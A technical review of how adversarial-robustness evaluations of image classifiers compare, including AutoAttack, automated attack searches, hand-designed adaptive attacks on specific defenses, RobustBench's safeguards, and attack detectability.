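The search first finds the best change to the network. It then tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, tests those on twice as many images, and repeats until one is left. Next, it removes the images on which this attack succeeded and looks for another attack on the rest. The result is usually a sequence of three attacks.

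Yao's group compared the tool with AutoAttack on 24 defenses. On ten of them, the tool produced adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the images. The largest gain was on a defense that rejects an image if the network isn't confident enough in its answer. An attack on this defense must make the network confidently wrong, but AutoAttack only looks for a wrong label. The defense's accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack, 39.54% under a sequence of three attacks from the tool, and 26.87% under a sequence of eight. It was 31.6% under an attack that the defense's developers had designed by hand, combined with black-box attacks.

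The tool needed much more time to defeat an adversarially trained version of k-winners-take-all. At ε = 4/255 with the usual time limit, it reduced accuracy to 63.56%, only slightly below AutoAttack's 64.91%. With a longer limit, it reduced accuracy to 17.70%, but the attack took 38 hours, compared with less than three for AutoAttack.

On five leading adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the tool's results were almost the same as AutoAttack's, ranging from 0.08 points lower to 0.02 points higher. The attacks it found for these models were all variations of APGD. They ran 1.6 to 3.6 times faster than AutoAttack, but finding them took 9 to 13 hours, so the whole process was slower.

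The group also added other defenses to one of these five models, a network from Wu and colleagues. This shows that the same network can be easy or hard to evaluate with AutoAttack, depending on the defenses added to it.

| Version of the network | AutoAttack | Attack search |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.04% | 60.01% |
| With image compression and distorted output scores | 60.72% | 60.04% |
| With random rotation of the image | 49.53% | 41.99% |

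Under AutoAttack, compression and distorted scores seemed to add 0.68 points of robust accuracy, but almost all of this gain disappeared under the search. Random rotation lowered robust accuracy in both tests, and AutoAttack underestimated the drop by 7.5 points. The two methods agreed on the original network, so the added defenses made AutoAttack less accurate.

### Have the figures converged?

The table compares the results of several groups that attacked the same two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from Gowal's group. It includes Composite Adversarial Attack, an earlier automatic method that chains attacks so that each starts from the previous one's output.

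| Method | Larger network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 65.88% | 62.80% |
| Composite Adversarial Attack | 65.87% | 62.77% |
| AutoAE | 65.83% | 62.79% |
| Attack search (Yao's A3) | – | 62.79% |
| Learned starting directions (Liu and Cheng's A3) | 65.78% | 62.70% |
| PMA with 16 other attacks | 65.82% | – |

The results for each network differ by at most 0.10 points, much less than defenses improved over the same period. The top RobustBench figure for CIFAR-10 in April 2026, 73.71%, is 14 points higher than the best in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison and 2.6 points higher than the best of the ten models that Xie's group tested. Adversarial training was still common near the top in 2024, when it produced nine of those ten models and one component of the mixture.

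A further loss of 0.1 or 0.2 points would therefore matter little overall, though it could reorder models with similar scores. But these attacks have so much in common that their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 17 attacks that Xie's group combined, 16 are versions of PGD. The other is FAB, which also uses gradients and found no new errors when the group added it last. None of the 17 is a black-box attack, so they could all miss the same adversarial examples.

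The 17 attacks together missed some adversarial examples that gradient search can find. On the larger Gowal network, the attack with learned starting directions left 65.78% accuracy on its own, compared with 65.82% for the 17 together. It must have succeeded on at least four images that they missed, unless differences between the two research groups' software explain the gap. The groups' AutoAttack figures for this network also differ, but only by one image.

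Some of the smallest improvements may also come from tuning attacks on the models used to evaluate them. Xie's group chose the length of PMA's first stage by testing five values on six models that also appear in its main results. On the three CIFAR-10 models in that test, the choice changed accuracy by up to 0.07 points. PMA beat the next-best single attack by only 0.03 to 0.16 points on the ten CIFAR-10 models.

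Chance also matters at this scale. Yao and colleagues report a standard deviation of up to 0.2 points between runs of their tool, which is larger than any difference they found on the five leading models.

It is harder to accuse AutoAE of overfitting, because its designers built it on one older network and ran it unchanged on 45 defenses. However, its candidate attacks came from researchers who had already tested them on adversarially trained networks. Yao's results on varied defenses show how badly a fixed ensemble can perform on other kinds of defense. The figures seem to have converged for gradient attacks on single, adversarially trained networks, but this does not extend to mixtures or to defenses that add other mechanisms.

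It also applies only to the images in the standard test sets. Xie and colleagues ran PMA on a million captioned images from the web, using five leading ImageNet models. These images had no ImageNet labels, so the group measured how often an attack failed to change the model's original answer. This share was above 59% on the usual ImageNet test images and below 19% on the web images. AutoAttack would have taken months on the full collection, so the group ran it on a random sample of 10,000. It failed on between 16.3% and 17.6% of the sample, at most 0.8 points below PMA's figure for any model.

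## When should an AutoAttack score not be taken at face value?

Croce and Hein (2020) re-evaluated published defenses by running the same attacks on every model. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and did not claim it was the ultimate attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) instead designed a separate attack by hand for each of thirteen published defenses. They weakened all thirteen and concluded that no automated tool could replace this work.

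Both groups can be right, because a test can be worth running on every defense and still badly overestimate some of them.

### Thirteen defenses broken by hand

Tramèr's group picked thirteen defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, choosing ones that relied on different ideas. Nearly all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks, but often they had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. For each defense, the group read the paper and the code, guessed why the original evaluation might have failed, and tested the guess with the simplest attack they could build. They needed no new techniques. The developers of twelve of the defenses confirmed the results.

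One of the thirteen defenses combines an ordinary classifier with ten adversarially trained detectors, one for each class. If the classifier labels an image a truck, the truck detector must accept the image, or the defense rejects it. The developers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. It could therefore use its limited changes to raise the ship detector's score when only the truck detector mattered. Tramèr's group instead targeted one wrong class at a time, first making the classifier choose that class and then raising the score of that class's detector. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

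Five of the thirteen defenses include a detector, and AutoAttack has no step for fooling one. A sixth defense assumes a limit on how many pixels the attacker may change, but Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack only under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits.

Much simpler changes broke other defenses. Pang's group had reported 48.4% accuracy at ε = 0.01 for its three-network ensemble. Tripling PGD's step size reduced this to 26%, running 250 steps instead of ten reduced it to 10%, and using three restarts reduced it to 7%. Switching to an attack that starts from a distant misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary toward the original left 5%, and repeating that attack left 0%. Most of the drop came from better step sizes and more steps, which AutoAttack handles automatically.

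### The four defenses that both studies attacked

The two studies have four defenses in common, although they did not always test the same network or use the same ε.

| Defense | AutoAttack | Hand-built attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 0% without adversarial training, 0.16% with it |
| New training loss (Pang), without adversarial training | 0.00% | under 0.5% |
| Three-network ensemble (Pang), without adversarial training | 0.00% at ε = 0.02 | 0% at ε = 0.01 |
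| ME-Net | 18.2% | 13% or 15%, depending on how it reconstructs the image |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 26.3% | 32% |

Tramèr and colleagues write that AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defenses, tested in both papers, that their own attacks had broken completely. The two papers' figures clearly support this for only one, k-winners-take-all.

ME-Net also kept some accuracy under AutoAttack, but the hand-built attack did not break it completely. To find out why, Tramèr's group removed the random deletion and reconstruction of pixels and attacked the network alone. They still could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, so training on damaged images had apparently made the network slightly robust. On the adversarially trained version, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to almost 6 points below what their attack reached. Both attacks averaged gradients over the defense's randomness,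 so the difference may come from AutoAttack's better step sizes, or the two groups may have tested different models.

### How k-winners-take-all defeats gradients

The k-winners-take-all defense passes on only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. The version that Tramèr's group attacked keeps a tenth of the outputs. The developers designed the defense to make gradients useless to an attacker.

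Suppose a layer has ten outputs, keeps only the largest and sets the rest to zero. If the first output is 2.00 and the second is 1.99, the layer passes on 2.00 from the first neuron. If a slight change to the image raises the second output by 0.02, the layer instead passes on 2.01 from the second neuron and zero from the first. This abrupt change in the next layer's input can also change which of that layer's outputs is largest. The gradient computed before the switch doesn't reflect this, because the second neuron's output was set to zero and had no effect on the rest of the network.

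Tramèr and colleagues plotted how the gap between the top two logits changed along a random direction. The gap stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again within a change of 0.1% to the input. A PGD step of 2/255 is about 0.8% of the pixel range, so one step can cross many jumps. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

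The developers had also tested the network on adversarial images made for a separately trained copy of it, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr's group point out that transferred images usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of about 50% robust accuracy or less.

Croce and Hein tested a network with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. Targeted FAB found no adversarial examples, targeted APGD left 32.34% accuracy, and Square Attack left 20.44%. The four attacks together left 18.50%, which was still far too high, since Square Attack with ten restarts and twice as many queries per run left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Croce and colleagues later reduced the accuracy to 7.40% with 30 restarts.

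Tramèr's group looked for a trend across a wider area instead of relying on the gradient at one point. To see why this helps, suppose the input is a single number, and the loss is 0 below 1 and 1 above it. The gradient at an input of 0 is zero. If the attacker adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 and averages the loss, the average is 0.16 at an input of 0 and 0.18 at 0.1, so the attacker can tell that the loss is higher to the right.

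At each of 100 steps, the group estimated the average local gradient from 20,000 random changes to the image. That takes two million passes through the network per image, over 200 times as many as a full AutoAttack run. The attack reduced accuracy from a reported 13.1% to 0% on a network without adversarial training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% on one with it. Croce and Hein tested a different architecture, so these results do not prove that the true robust accuracy of their network, which AutoAttack measured as 18.50%, is close to zero.

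The 0.16% robust accuracy also shows that adding k-winners-take-all destroyed the robustness that adversarial training normally provides. PGD could not reliably find adversarial examples for this network, so training on PGD's images did little to make it robust. ME-Net had a milder version of the same problem, with 32% robust accuracy after adversarial training, compared with over 40% for the same architecture with adversarial training alone.

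### RobustBench's safeguards

Croce and colleagues decided that RobustBench should give reliable scores for some defenses rather than accept all of them. They therefore set three rules for models:

- **The gradients must not be zero in general.** This excludes defenses that round pixel values, for example. Evaluators can attack such defenses with BPDA, but they have to choose a suitable approximation for each one.
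- **The model must always give the same output for the same image.** Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and it also changes what robust accuracy means, since the label can differ between runs.
- **The model must not run an optimization loop when it classifies an image.** Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Mixup Inference, another of the thirteen defenses, shows why it is hard for a standard procedure to handle randomness. The defense blends the input with other images chosen at random and averages the network's outputs. Its developers ran PGD several times, averaged the altered images, and measured about 57% accuracy. Tramèr's group included the blending in every PGD step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The same network had 42.5% accuracy without the defense, so almost all of the apparent benefit was gone.

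The three rules do not exclude k-winners-take-all, which has nonzero gradients, always gives the same output for the same input, and runs no optimization loop. Because of this case, Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack show a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. On k-winners-take-all, it lowered accuracy by over 10 points more. In 2021, this was the only model on the leaderboard with the warning.

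The warning is a reason to check a score more closely, not proof that the score is wrong. It would probably appear for Mądry's MNIST network, because Square Attack left accuracy about 2 points lower than the best gradient attack did. Yet attacks that use more computation have brought that network's accuracy less than half a point below its AutoAttack score. A score can also be wrong when no warning appears, because Square Attack makes only 5,000 queries per image and may miss the same adversarial examples as the gradient attacks.

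RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached, so readers can see the 7.40% for k-winners-take-all next to AutoAttack's 18.50%. The maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted models themselves. They accept some entries temporarily without the model's weights, but mark them as unverified. A score that appears only in a defense's own paper has not gone through these checks.

### High scores on newer defenses

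Several large overestimates of robustness since 2020 involve randomized defenses, which RobustBench's rules exclude. The best-known case is diffusion-based purification, which lost its apparent robustness once attackers computed its gradients correctly. According to Talluri, taking a majority vote over several cleaned versions of each image did not prevent this loss, and a second study independently confirmed the loss for several kinds of purification.

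The Ensemble Everything Everywhere defense combines predictions from several of a network's layers and several noisy versions of the image at different resolutions. Its developers reported high robust accuracy under AutoAttack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* found that the randomness and the way the defense combined its predictions masked the gradients. Standard adaptive techniques then removed most of the reported robustness.

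In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, almost 3 points above the top RobustBench figure from April. The network had no adversarial training. Its neurons behave like coupled oscillators that start from random positions and pull their neighbors toward a consistent state.

This score calls for caution. Because the starting positions are random, it comes from AutoAttack's version for randomized classifiers, which leaves out FAB and Square Attack. The paper notes that the result is not directly comparable with scores for deterministic models. It also cites a score of 71.29% under the same version for DiffPure, a diffusion-based purification defense, so a high score on this test does not guarantee robustness.

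The paper also ran PGD, Square Attack, transferred images and random noise, but these are all general-purpose tests. Robust accuracy dropped sharply when the oscillators had four dimensions instead of two, although accuracy on the original images rose. Two-dimensional oscillators may be more robust, or their gradients may just be harder for attacks to use. An attack designed for the oscillators could help distinguish these explanations.

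Even TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, can mask gradients. Talluri cites a 2025 study that found this under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight on the loss's robustness term.

### Shortened runs and changed settings

Researchers sometimes change AutoAttack's settings to save time or to suit an unusual model. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), Wang adds a final step to adversarially trained networks. This step assigns each image to the class with the nearest prototype, which is a typical set of internal features. The prototypes depend partly on the original network's labels for the current batch of images. If an attack flips one of those labels, the prototypes change abruptly, so the defense is discontinuous, like k-winners-take-all.

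Wang acknowledges that this obscures the gradients and replaces the standard evaluation with a set of attacks. APGD attacks the original network and a smoothed version of the new one, and Wang tests the resulting images on the real model. Square Attack runs directly on the real model. Wang reports the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks.

Wang found 74.1% robust accuracy for a network from Bartoldson and colleagues without the new step and 76.4% with it. RobustBench lists the original network at 73.71%, 0.4 points below Wang's first figure. For a network from another group, Wang's 71.3% is 0.6 points above the AutoAttack result that Xie and colleagues reported. For one from Cui's group, the two figures are almost equal, at 67.7% and 67.75%.

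Weaker attack settings could explain differences of about half a point, but they are probably not the only cause. Accuracy on original images also differs, and attack settings cannot affect it. Wang reports 92.9% for Cui's network, while Xie's group reported 92.16%. The two evaluations may have used different test images or different versions of the network.

Comparing 76.4% with the leaderboard's 73.71% would therefore exaggerate the improvement. The gain of 2.3 points is a better measure because Wang used the same settings for both versions. But if the new step makes the attacks less effective, part of that gain may not be real.

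An evaluator who skips Square Attack to save time also loses the warning that depends on it. On k-winners-take-all, using only the gradient attacks would have left accuracy over 10 points higher, with no sign that anything was wrong.

### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. This is a good reason not to rely on any fixed set of attacks. It is a weaker argument against a system that studies each defense and designs a new attack for it, as the group did by hand.

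The 2021 attack search from Yao and colleagues beat a hand-designed attack on one defense, but it could only combine attacks, losses and network changes that people had given it.

Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark from Carlini and others that tested how well AI agents can read a defense's code and write an attack from scratch. The best agent broke 75% of defenses presented as simplified exercises, like those in security competitions, but only 13% of defenses in their original code. A stronger model broke 54% of the simplified defenses and 21% of those in their original code.

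Talluri attributes the gap to practical problems in real code, such as complicated libraries and conflicting software versions. If that is right, much of the difficulty was in getting the code to work rather than in finding an attack. AI coding agents have improved greatly since 2025, so these figures probably understate what they can do now. The results are evidence that some adaptive attacks can be automated, but an agent that fails to break a defense still provides only an upper bound on the defense's robustness.

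### Are the altered images realistic?

An AutoAttack score applies only to the threat set used in the test. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark that ran nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models. When the attacker could choose the worst attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing. Accuracy was this low partly because the worst case includes the strongest settings. Still, the result shows that robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to others.

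In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue instead that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong at ε = 8/255, because its changes to the input are so easy to detect that they would rarely succeed in practice.

Their detector uses a Fourier transform to break an image into patterns of different frequencies. A simple classifier, such as a random forest (a collection of decision trees), then learns to tell attacked images from originals. Another version does the same with the network's internal features. The group multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of attacked images the detector missed. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with a random forest.

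| Attack | Success without a detector | Undetected success, image only | Undetected success, internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0.00% | 0.33% |
| PGD | 99.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.33% | 47.00% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 42.67% | 40.67% |

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest change that fools the network. APGD and Square Attack accept any change within ε and don't try to minimize it. Random guessing would miss half of all attacks, so the detector was practically useless against DeepFool.

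The detector also raises false alarms. The group reports an F1 score of 96.31% for the image-only detector on AutoAttack. F1 accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and original images, this score implies that the detector wrongly flagged about 8% of the originals.

Lorenz and colleagues tested a network without adversarial training. Such a network usually fails under changes much smaller than 8/255, so attacks that minimize the change have a large advantage. Every attack needs larger changes to fool a robust network, and these might be easier to detect. They repeated the AutoAttack tests on other datasets with smaller limits on the change and still found the attack easy to detect, but they did not test the adversarially trained networks that RobustBench ranks.

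AutoAttack also does nothing to avoid detection, whereas an attacker who knows about a detector can target it along with the classifier. One of the thirteen defenses in Tramèr's study adds random noise to an image and checks whether the logits change unusually. Its developers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks at ε = 8/255. It works on standard attacks because PGD tends to make the network abnormally confident. Attacks that minimize the change to the image are also detectable, because they end so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can flip the label.

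Tramèr's group avoided both problems by imitating an ordinary image. They took an unaltered image x_t from another class and changed the attacked image x′ to minimize

‖ z(x′) − z(x_t) ‖²

where z is the network's vector of logits. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 10% to 17% of the altered images, depending on its settings. When the group also averaged over the random noise, it caught none. They broke another detector just as thoroughly, leaving 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no attacks detected.

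The group did not attack the Fourier detector, so these results do not prove it would fail the same way. They also expect the logit-matching attack to work poorly on adversarially trained classifiers, whose logits are much harder to match to those of another image. A detector might therefore add some protection to a robust network, but measuring how much would require an attack that targets both.
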